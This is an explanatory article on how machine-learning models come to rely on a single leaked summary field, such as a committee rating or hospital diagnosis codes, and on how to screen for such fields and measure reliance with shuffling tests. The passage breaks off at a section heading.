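# Detecting when a model relies on a single leaked summary feature in its input

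## What a leaked summary feature is and why models lean on it

Suppose a university keeps a file on each applicant with school grades, an essay, and an overall rating from 1 to 6, which a committee assigned after reading the grades and the essay. The university trains a model on several thousand of these files to predict who received an offer, and the model is right on 95% of the files it wasn't trained on. It may have learned something about the grades and essays that lead to offers, or only that committees make offers to the people they rate highly. The accuracy would be 95% in either case. The difference shows when the university runs the model on new applications before the committee has met. At that point a prediction would be useful, but the rating is still blank.

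A model's *label* is the outcome it has to predict, here the offer. The *prediction time* is the moment in real use when the model must give its answer. A *summary feature* is a single input field that condenses a judgement about the whole case, such as a score, rank, rating or code. A *leaked feature* is an input that carries information about the label that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. The committee's rating is always a summary feature, but it is a leaked feature only if the university wants its predictions before the committee meets. A dean who wants to estimate after the meeting how many offers will go out can legitimately use the rating.

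### The legitimacy criterion

The definition of leakage goes back to Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman (2012), who describe it in *Leakage in data mining* as the introduction of information about the label that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They drew on their own industry projects and on controversies in public prediction contests, including the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark that compares several kinds of leakage, states the same criterion in terms of prediction time. Whether a field leaks therefore depends largely on whether someone filled it in before the model had to make its prediction.

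Applying the word "legitimately" still requires judgement. No statistic computed from the files can replace that judgement, because the files do not record what the model is for. Kaufman and colleagues therefore base their definition on an explicit statement of the modelling goal. DataEval's software documentation page *Data Leakage* gives the example of a model that learns to read the on-screen display in its training images instead of the target in the scene. The model loses this cue when it is given images without the display. Spotting the problem requires knowing how the images were produced.

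Two other problems have similar names. In a privacy leak, a model reveals private details of the people in its training data, which is unrelated to the admissions rating. The second problem involves *held-out data*, the cases a modeller sets aside during training to test the model on later. In a common version, k-fold cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "test-to-train leakage" when information from the test set gets into training. The paper cites a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain images. The journal retracted the study because the researchers had chosen their input features in a leakage-prone way, and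 a corrected analysis found no predictive power.

A clean split fixes that kind of error but not a leaked feature. The committee's rating is also in the held-out files, where it agrees with the offers just as well, so the held-out score is as inflated as the training score. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) summarises a taxonomy by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that has one class for poor separation of training and test data and another for features that a model should not use because they can stand in for the correct answer.

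The usual score for a held-out test is accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 10 applicants in 100 receive offers, a model that rejects everybody is 90% accurate. *AUROC* avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The model that rejects everybody also gets 0.5, because it gives all applicants the same score. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 values for each class, with every class counted equally. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the cases assigned to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model found. The model that rejects everybody has an F1 of about 0.95 on rejections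 and 0 on offers, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

### Four questions that sound alike

Saying that a model "depends on the rating" can mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Sufficiency* is how well the label can be predicted from the suspect field alone, in this case the rating. It is a property of the data, so one can measure it before the model in question exists, by fitting a small model to the rating alone. An AUROC of 0.97 would show that a model could predict the label that well without using the essays, but not that any particular model does so.

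*Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output depends on a field, in this case the rating. Two models with equal accuracy on the same files can differ completely in their reliance on the rating if the files offer more than one way to reach the right answer. Finding out whether this model uses the rating requires altering that field and observing the effect on the model's output or accuracy.

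*Recoverability* is how well a model performs when the modeller retrains it without the suspect field, in this case the rating. It can be high even if the original model relied entirely on the rating, since a model that ignored the essays while the rating was available can learn to use them once it is gone. The modeller can then delete the field with little loss in performance. A large drop after retraining is harder to interpret, because either the grades and essays hold no more information or the training failed to find it.

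Using the rating may or may not be wrong, and none of the three measurements can show which. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) distinguishes leaking features from defining features. Some illnesses have a consensus definition based on physiological measurements, and a model can legitimately diagnose them from those measurements, even though they nearly fix the label. High sufficiency therefore doesn't prove leakage. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same point about photographs of birds in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A model that sorts waterbirds from landbirds by the water in the background is at fault if the task is to recognise the bird, but not if the task is to classify by habitat. They also insist that the strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether it is spurious, so even a perfect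 correlation can be spurious.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is meant to test. Shortcuts and leaked features overlap, but they are not the same. If the university asks a model for a second opinion on the essays after the committee has met, the rating is available at prediction time, so nothing has leaked from the future. A model that copies the rating has still taken a shortcut, because the university wanted an independent reading.

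### Why training settles on the easiest field

Logistic regression is the simplest model that shows the mechanism. It multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. With all weights at zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every case. Training then changes the weights in small steps so as to reduce a loss, which is $-\log p$ for a positive case ($y = 1$) and $-\log(1-p)$ for a negative one ($y = 0$). The slope of this loss with respect to a single weight, its gradient, comes out as

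$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \text{average over cases of } (p - y)\,x_j$$

and each step moves the weight a little way against the slope. The factor $(p - y)$ is the model's current error on a case. It does not carry the subscript $j$: the weight on the rating and the weight on every aspect of the essay learn from the same error.

At the first training step, if half the files ended in offers and all inputs are scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, the size of the gradient for each input's weight is half the correlation between that input and the label. The gradient is 0.45 for a rating that correlates with offers at 0.9, and 0.15 for a measurable quality of the essay that correlates at 0.3, so the rating's weight starts out growing three times as fast. Once the rating alone has moved $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 for an applicant who received an offer, the error on that file has shrunk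 from 0.5 to 0.05. Because the error is a tenth of what it was, the file contributes a tenth as much to the update of the essay's weight, however informative the essay is.

The remaining error comes disproportionately from files where the rating is wrong. If the rating points the right way on 95 files out of 100, and the model gives the outcome it points to a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05 on each of those 95 files and 0.95 on each of the other five. Each group contributes 4.75, so total error falls from 50 to 9.5, and half of it comes from just five files. If the rating is always right, the error goes towards zero on every file.

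In logistic regression, this is partly a matter of speed. Unless the inputs separate the two classes perfectly, the loss has a single lowest point, and with enough steps the weights reach it regardless of which moved first. The essay's weight then reflects what the essay adds once the rating is known, which may be almost nothing. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights give a low loss, so the order of learning can determine which one training reaches.

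A summary feature is also less noisy than the raw material. Steinmann and colleagues report that models tend towards a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut is. An essay is a very noisy input, and the committee has already reduced it, together with the grades, to one digit. The loss rewards correct labels however the model reaches them, so it doesn't penalise copying the digit.

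### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers worked out this mechanism for neural networks between 2018 and 2023. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named it *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analysed small networks with the same error term, label minus predicted probability, and found that the most frequent features in a dataset prevented the network from learning rarer features that were just as informative. Their proofs need strong assumptions, such as a straight boundary that can separate the classes. They saw the effect as partly beneficial, a kind of built-in preference for the simplest explanation.

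*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks trained on artificial datasets relied entirely on the simplest predictive feature. Each case in these datasets is a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. For one number, a single threshold separates the two classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so a model needs several cuts to separate them. When the researchers randomised the single-threshold number, the networks' AUC (here the area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC) fell from 1.0 to 0.5. When they randomised all the banded numbers instead, it stayed at 1.0, even with 249 banded numbers and only one easy one. Networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy on the banded numbers when the easy one was absent from training, so neither capacity nor sample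 size was the obstacle.

An image version gave the same result. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given the photographs alone.

In one variant, Shah and colleagues made the easy number less reliable, so that it alone supported only 95% accuracy, while the harder ones supported 100%. The networks still relied exclusively on the easy number and stopped at about 95%. An easy field can thus lower accuracy even on data where it is present and behaves as it did in training. Neither ensembles of several networks nor adversarial training, a standard method for making models robust, removed the bias, though the datasets were built to expose it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023),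 in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the earlier work was limited to semi-synthetic data because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They provided a rigorous analysis for networks with one hidden layer.

Also in 2020, Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of the starvation idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Their proof covers a simplified setting, a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. They then looked for the effect in practice.

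Their experiment with coloured digits closely resembles the admissions file. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The researchers tinted each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. They also deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, which limits the accuracy possible from shape alone to 75%. Ordinary training produced 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, far below chance. The same training on grey digits gave 73.5% and 73.0%. The label was therefore almost as recoverable from shape as the 75% limit allowed, but the network trained on coloured digits relied on colour heavily enough to fail the test.

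Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps a network from becoming so confident that its error disappears. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape, and relied on shape when the two conflicted. Because they tuned the penalty with access to the test set, the result is better evidence that the network could learn shape than that the penalty would work in practice. They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. They see no harm in learning the arrows, only in failing to learn the game. They add that starvation may even help if the arrows will always be there, because it keeps weaker and possibly accidental features out of the model.

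### Measuring which feature wins

This leaves "easy" rather loosely defined outside artificial data. A recent set of experiments on language models quantifies it. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model, adjusting its weights so that it could tell Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the type of text (code or prose) was enough to separate the training passages perfectly. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, where the two properties conflict, and it classified them by language.

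The experimenters repeated this with 37 properties, including emotional tone, capital letters, a planted random string, lying and sycophancy. These yielded 663 usable pairs and, since each pair can coincide in two ways, 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages from a shared pool of topics, so that the topic would not reveal a passage's properties, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended properties. The main model tested was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each contest, the experimenters took the classifier's log-odds in favour of one property and averaged them across the two conflicting kinds of passage. They then gave every property a single *feature strength*, such that the difference between two strengths predicts the margin between them, much as chess ratings predict results.

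One number per property, its strength, was nearly enough to predict the winner of each pair. Strengths fitted on all other pairs correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. Language and "leetspeak" spelling (4 for a, 3 for e) were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, though harmfulness was more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model.

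The rankings for probes and fine-tuned models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63), so how easy a feature is depends on the training method as well as the data. Adding counterexamples, passages in which the properties conflict and the label follows the weaker one, made classifiers rely more on the weaker property. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data, which is consistent with the arithmetic of exceptions in logistic regression. Adding a whole group of such passages got classifiers to use the weaker property in 69% of pairs, but failed systematically when the gap in strength was large. Stating the intended property in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes.

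An AI system ran most of these experiments to a human's design. The researcher in charge put about 80% on the overall story being correct, but expected at least one of the conclusions to be wrong. The 37 properties also didn't include a rating of the whole text. It would be surprising if a digit giving the verdict ranked low, but nobody measured that in these experiments.

### Language models that never trained on the files

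The gradient argument concerns a model trained on the admissions files. Many users now instead paste the grades, the essay and the committee's rating into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model for a decision. That model can also rely on the rating, even though its weights do not change and its training may not have included any files from this university.

The most likely reason is that the same mechanism operated earlier, on other text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge range of documents, and many of them put a score near a verdict, such as product reviews with stars, referees' reports with a recommendation, and marked schoolwork with comments. The score makes the verdict's tone much easier to predict than the pages of argument do. A model that uses the score to predict the verdict lowers its loss on all of these documents, and the habit would transfer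 to an admissions file with no further training. This is an inference from how such models learn. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which a language model acts as a judge and sees an earlier judge's score.

Examples in the prompt can add to this reliance. If a user pastes in five past files with their decisions as examples, the rating and the decision probably agree in all five. The feature-strength experiments also tested this kind of prompt, putting correlated examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Over 32 pairs of properties, the winners followed roughly the same ranking as under fine-tuning (a rank correlation of about 0.63), but the margins were about six times smaller. The 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely do the task this way, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in larger models.

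The four questions also apply to a prompted model, except that nobody retrains it, so the closest equivalent to recoverability is how well it performs when the user deletes the rating from the prompt. The wording of the request also matters more than it does for a conventional classifier. If the user asks what the committee is likely to decide, the rating is excellent evidence and a sensible human reader would use it too, but if the user asks for a fresh assessment of the essay, relying on the rating defeats the purpose. Any measurement of a language model's reliance therefore applies to the model with that particular prompt, and a different prompt may give a different result.

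## How near-label fields enter the data and how to screen for them

A modeller can look for leaked features before training. In the documented cases, the dataset's builders computed the label from the leaked field, someone filled in the field after the outcome, the field records someone's reaction to the outcome, or it reveals where the data came from.

### Labels computed from the field

Two public datasets for autism screening contain people's answers to a ten-item questionnaire, their total score, some demographic details and a yes-or-no label for autistic traits. One covers 1,054 toddlers, and the other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults, who answered a different questionnaire. Several machine-learning studies have reported accuracies above 95% on these data. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited both datasets in *Label leakage unmasked* and found that the label was not a diagnosis.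 In the toddler data, the score determines the label. All 728 toddlers who scored above 3 have a positive label, and the other 326 have a negative one. A cut-off of 6 fits the older group less well, because 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or higher have a negative label, although nobody who scored lower has a positive one.

The auditors merged the datasets and trained a range of models on three sets of inputs. With all the inputs, the best models reached an AUROC of 1.000. Without the score but with the ten answers that make it up, the best result was still 0.946, because the models could use those answers in its place. With only age, sex, family history and jaundice at birth, it was 0.766. The perfect result is a little odd given the 1,076 exceptions. Presumably the label in the older group follows a more precise rule than "6 or more", and the models learned it.

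The ten answers define only the questionnaire's own result, unlike measurements that define an illness, and adding them up doesn't require a model. A high AUROC on this label is no evidence that a model can detect autism. Testing that would require a comparison with clinicians' diagnoses. Ben Ammar and Karamti expect the same problem with depression and anxiety questionnaires that have fixed cut-offs, and with risk scores that hospitals calculate from their own records.

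### Fields filled in after the outcome

Hospitals describe each stay with diagnosis codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), largely for billing, and finalise them only after discharge. Suppose a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies of a cardiac arrest days later. The finished record lists all of these, although only the abdominal pain was known on the first day.

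*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well diagnostic codes alone predict death in hospital, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from one Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. Of these admissions, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. The researchers trained models on earlier admissions and tested them on later ones from different patients. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. Random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, reached 0.971 and 0.973. All three beat published models that used many more kinds of input from the same data.

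The codes that mattered most explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. XGBoost ranked do-not-resuscitate status first, and the random forest ranked palliative care first. A code for brain death effectively records the outcome, and codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status show that clinicians already expected the patient to die.

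A stranger code, superficial injury to the cornea (a scratched eye), was the 17th most important input to XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document a scratched eye when they have nothing worse to deal with, so the code marks a stable patient. That is a guess, because the ranking measures how much a code improved the fit, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Corneal scratches are also a known hazard for deeply sedated patients, who are sicker than average. Under either explanation, the code reflects how the stay went, which nobody knows at the start. The logistic regression also gave large weights to acute sinusitis and temporary loss of vision. Removing every code that sounds related to dying would have left all of these in.

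An AUROC of 0.97 measures how well the codes together predict the label, and some of that performance is legitimate. Clinicians know about some conditions on arrival, such as diabetes or a broken leg, and a model could properly use those. The study does not show how much of the performance comes from leakage, because MIMIC-IV holds only the final list of codes, with no record of when each one became known, and the researchers did not fit a comparison model restricted to codes from earlier stays.

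To check how common the practice is, the same team collected 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, starting with those with the most citations per year. Ninety-two predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as bad, but concede that they have no evidence for it. The count doesn't show how much the codes improved any of the 37 models.

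### Records of somebody's reaction

Ye and colleagues built a model to predict who would develop high blood pressure within the next year, and reported an AUROC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, pointed out that five of the model's six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and losartan. Doctors had probably already diagnosed many of the patients taking these drugs, so for those patients the model was predicting when the diagnosis would be entered in their records.

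A date check would not catch this, because the prescription comes before the recorded diagnosis and is available at prediction time. The problem is the label, which marks when the diagnosis was recorded, not when the disease began. The model may predict that entry accurately and still be useless to a doctor, who can infer high blood pressure from the prescription alone. Antibiotic orders in sepsis prediction and readers' ratings in admissions pose a similar problem, since both record what someone has already concluded about the case.

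Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues could not say how far the AUROC would fall without the drugs, and asked Ye's team to report it. To show how large such effects can be, they trained a model to predict intensive care admission in COVID-19 patients. One input was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission to intensive care. Dropping it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

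### Identifiers and other traces of how the data came together

In the data for the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, patient numbers predicted breast cancer when they should have had no connection to it. Entrants had to detect the disease from mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008), the winners' account, reports that 36% of patients with numbers below 20,000 had cancer, compared with 1% of those between 100,000 and 500,000 and 1.7% of those above 4,000,000. All 18 cancer patients in the top group had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, a range that included only three healthy people. The organisers later explained that they had pooled cases from different periods to get more cancers.

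The test data had the same pattern, so the held-out scores did not reveal the problem. One task was to make the longest possible list of patients who were certainly healthy, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the patient numbers, the team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, but with the numbers they reached around 1,100 before making one.

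Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem, because the 117 image measurements partly predicted them. Using only the harmless spots in the images, so that cancer itself could not give the group away, the team predicted which range a patient's number fell in, with an AUROC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it.

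Removing a label from the data can itself leave a trace of it. In another 2008 contest, run by the operations-research society INFORMS, entrants had to find hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes, which left some records marked as medical but with no condition listed. In the test data, all of these records were pneumonia cases. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, estimate that this leak alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole model scored 0.83. Entrants could benefit from the leak without noticing it. A logistic regression scored 0.80 when it treated the number of codes as a numeric variable, and 0.88 when it gave each count its own weight, because it could then weight "no codes" separately.

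The autism data also have a trace of this sort. About 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, against about 30% of the older group, so the age group indicates which questionnaire a person answered and how often it came out positive. When Ben Ammar and Karamti kept the datasets separate, the AUROC from demographics alone fell from 0.766 to 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the rest. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a version that comes from how researchers divide hospital records. If the sepsis cases run from admission to the onset of sepsis and the other cases run to discharge, anything that tends to happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, marks a patient as negative.

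Whether such a trace is a fault depends on how the model will be used. Rosset and colleagues argue that patient numbers could be a legitimate input if they corresponded to regions with different cancer rates and the model would be used in those regions. The region itself would then be a better field. Lasko and colleagues add that radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

### Checking where each field came from

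Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that finding it requires understanding how each input relates to the outcome over time. Rosset and colleagues give a rule for models that must predict at time *t*: every input must have the value it had at *t*, and the outcome must come later. A modeller who can follow this rule avoids leakage from the future.

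Databases overwrite old values. Rosset and colleagues ran into this problem at IBM while predicting which companies would buy its products. They had each company's purchase history up to a fixed date, but its website only as it looked at the time of the study. The word "Websphere", an IBM product, was an excellent predictor of buying Websphere, most likely because customers mentioned the product on their sites after buying it. The team deleted the obvious product names but admitted that subtler leaks might remain.

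Timestamps can also mislead. American hospitals attach a flag to each diagnosis code showing whether the condition was present on admission. This flag is an unreliable filter because coders add it after they have assigned the codes, so it describes the first day with hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend going by the time the record system stored an entry, and fixing the prediction time before choosing any inputs. They also want each paper to state when every class of variable becomes available. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, though they can still change later in disputes with insurers.

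A study can have "prediction" in its title without predicting a later outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. It counted a study as forward-looking only if it had an identifiable starting time, inputs from that time or before, a later outcome and a known interval between them. Of the 169 studies, 46 had a component that clearly qualified, and 122 detected or classified existing disease.

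Missing values need as much scrutiny as recorded ones. In *REFORMS*, a 32-item reporting checklist for research based on machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to report the share of missing data separately for each outcome class. Those figures might well have revealed the blanks in the pneumonia records.

### Scoring one field at a time

Provenance checks are slow, and a hospital table can have thousands of columns. A quick calculation can suggest where to start. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, use a leakage score for a single field *f*. For each value the field takes, find the commonest label among the cases with that value and guess it for all of them. The score is the share of correct guesses:

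$$L(f) = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{N}\,\max_{c}\,\hat p(y = c \mid f = v)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_v$ is the number with value $v$, and $\hat p$ is the share of those $n_v$ cases that have label $c$.

Suppose the university has files on 100 past applicants, of whom it admitted 30. The committee rated 28 of them high and admitted 27 of those. It rated 72 low and admitted 3. The best guess for a high rating is "admitted", which is right 27 times, and the best guess for a low rating is "rejected", which is right 69 times. So $L$ is 96/100, or 0.96. That sounds close to perfect, but guessing "rejected" for everybody already gives 0.70. The corrected score measures how much of the remaining distance the field covers, where $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of the commonest label:

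$$L^*(f) = \frac{L(f) - p_{\text{maj}}}{1 - p_{\text{maj}}} = \frac{0.96 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.87$$

Put another way, knowing the rating removes 26 of the 30 errors.

The correction matters most when one outcome is rare. Chakravorty and Elsayed applied the score to DS2OS, a dataset of 357,952 records of traffic between networked devices, of which 97.2% are normal and the rest are attacks. All 12 fields have an $L$ of at least 0.97, including two location fields that carry no information. After the correction, those two score 0.000, most of the others score between 0.29 and 0.50, and the timestamp scores 0.998. The attacks took place in blocks of time, so the timestamp was almost a copy of the label. With all 12 fields, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.999 on attacks. Removing the timestamp lowered the F1 to 0.90, and also removing the other identifiers and addresses lowered it to slightly over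 0.8.

A high score does not prove a leak. If every case has its own identifier, $L$ is 1 even if the identifiers were assigned at random, because each value occurs once and its most common label is the label of that one case. A legitimate field can also score high. If the field in the example were "passed the entrance examination", which applicants take months before the committee meets, instead of "rated high by the committee", and the counts stayed the same, $L^*$ would still be 0.87, because the formula contains only counts.

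A low score also doesn't clear a field. Chakravorty and Elsayed flag fields at 0.95, so the committee's rating would pass unflagged. Missing the patient numbers from the KDD Cup is more serious. Guessing "healthy" for all 1,712 patients is wrong 118 times. Sorting the patients into the number ranges changes the best guess in only one range, which has 18 cancers and three healthy people, and reduces the errors to 103. The corrected score is therefore 15/118, or about 0.13, even though the leak helped to win the competition. The difference between a 36% risk and a 1% risk doesn't affect the score, because "healthy" is the better guess in both groups. It does affect the AUROC, which is higher when riskier groups are ranked first and is roughly 0.95 for the same ranges, so it makes sense to compute both.

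Testing the guesses on cases that weren't used to choose them solves the problem with random identifiers, because none of the new numbers will have appeared before. But it would also hide the leak in the KDD Cup numbers unless someone had first grouped them into ranges.

A leak can also be spread over several fields or blurred by noise. Each of the ten autism questions may have only a modest score, but together they determine the toddlers' label. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a stress test with 20 planted columns. Some are copies of the label that are correct only 90%, 80%, 70% or 50% of the time. For two equally common classes, those copies would have corrected scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Six of the 20 columns are in tables one or two links away from the main table, so a screen of the main table alone would miss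 them.

In practice the score works best for deciding which fields to put through the provenance check first. Chakravorty and Elsayed use it in much this way. They removed one address field with a corrected score of 0.335 and kept another with 0.333, because they judged that the first identified particular devices and the second described behaviour that might recur elsewhere.

### How much different leaks inflate results

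*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* compares five common mistakes under the same conditions. It tests each mistake on eight datasets with three types of model and five random splits. This gives 600 pairs of results in total, each with one result with the mistake and one without. A point here is 0.01 of AUROC.

| Mistake | What happens | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | Each category becomes the average label of its cases, test cases included | +2.42 points |
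| Feature selection before the split | The choice of inputs uses the test labels | +1.93 points |
| Duplicates | A fifth of the test cases also appear in training | +1.52 points |
| Scaling before the split | Means and spreads include the test cases | −0.01 points |
| Filling gaps before the split | Medians include the test cases | −0.11 points |

Mistakes that expose test labels or test cases raise the score, and the other two make no clear difference. Target encoding is especially relevant because it creates a leaked summary feature. In a category of *c* cases, a test case's own label makes up about 1/*c* of its encoded value. In a further experiment with randomly assigned categories, this inflated the score by 5.87 points when categories held about two cases each and by 0.61 points when they held fifty. With one case per category and no smoothing, the encoded value would be the label itself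 and would allow a perfect score, as the unique identifier does.

These modest numbers don't apply to a committee's rating or a discharge code, because the benchmark expressly excludes stand-ins for the label, measurements from after the outcome and leaks through time. Where researchers have measured those, the effects are much larger. Ventilation added 12 points in the COVID-19 test by Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, and the autism score and answers together added 23 points over demographics, although the answers would be legitimate inputs for some purposes. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports that the AUROC rose above 0.98 in a control experiment where the researchers deliberately kept measurements from after the complication they were predicting.

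The size of the increase also depends on the model and on how well the legitimate inputs predict the label. Duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where models without leakage averaged an AUROC of 0.703, and practically nothing on a set of wine measurements, where they already averaged 0.997. A model can therefore rely on a leaked field without any visible rise in its test score.

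## Removing or shuffling the field on held-out cases

After screening identifies a suspect field, a modeller can use held-out cases to measure the field's sufficiency and recoverability, and the model's reliance on it. Each measurement needs its own procedure, though modellers tend to call every result the field's "importance".

To measure sufficiency, the university trains a new model with the committee's rating as its only input and tests it on held-out files. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) compares such a model with one that has no inputs and always makes the same prediction. A model may still rely on a field that does poorly in this test. In the guide's example, the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, so it can be predicted perfectly from both tosses together but no better than chance from either one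 alone.

The university measures the model's reliance on the rating by changing the held-out files without retraining the model. It can blank the rating in every file, run the model again and record how much worse it does. It can also shuffle the ratings at random, so that most applicants get someone else's. Shuffling keeps the number of high and low ratings the same but removes the relationship between ratings and applicants.

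To measure recoverability, the university deletes the rating from the training files as well, retrains from scratch by the same method, and compares the new model with the old one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that comparing two models cannot measure how much either model relies on the field. They call what the comparison does measure "algorithm reliance", because the two models share the training algorithm.

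Blanking the field often means choosing a replacement value, because many models need a number in every field. If the software stores a missing rating as 0 on a scale from 1 to 6, every applicant gets a rating that no committee has ever given. Filling in the average rating instead may give a very different result. The sensible choice is to handle missing ratings as the live system will. If the model has to run before the committee meets, blanking the held-out files this way reproduces the failure the university is worried about.

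### Permutation importance

The usual name for the shuffling test is *permutation importance*. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. Write $f$ for the trained model, $X_j$ for the suspect field, $X_{-j}$ for all the other fields, $Y$ for the label and $L$ for a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled field, then

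$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j}))\big]$$

which is the average loss after shuffling minus the average loss before.

In the screening example, the committee rated 28 of the 100 past applicants high, and the university admitted 30. A model that admits everyone with a high rating is wrong about 4 of the 100. After shuffling, 28 random applicants have high ratings, and the model is right with probability 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70, or about 0.59. The error rate rises from 0.04 to 0.41, so the importance of the rating is 0.37. The model now does worse than one that rejects everybody, because it still relies on the rating, which is now random.

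Fisher and colleagues prefer to divide the loss after scrambling the field by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Here the ratio is about 10. When the leak is nearly perfect, the original loss is close to zero, so the ratio can be enormous and unstable. The difference between the two losses is probably safer to report.

The result of a single shuffle also depends on chance. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) average over repeated shuffles in *xplainfi*, a software package for these measures. Fisher and colleagues remove this variation entirely by giving each case the field value of every other case in turn. Neither method accounts for variation in which cases are in the test set. To address that, Burk and colleagues distinguish tests on one fitted model, which use its loss on each case in a single test set, from tests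 on a training method, which require repeatedly splitting the data and refitting the model. An auditor checking the model the university has already bought needs the test on the fitted model.

### Files that could not exist

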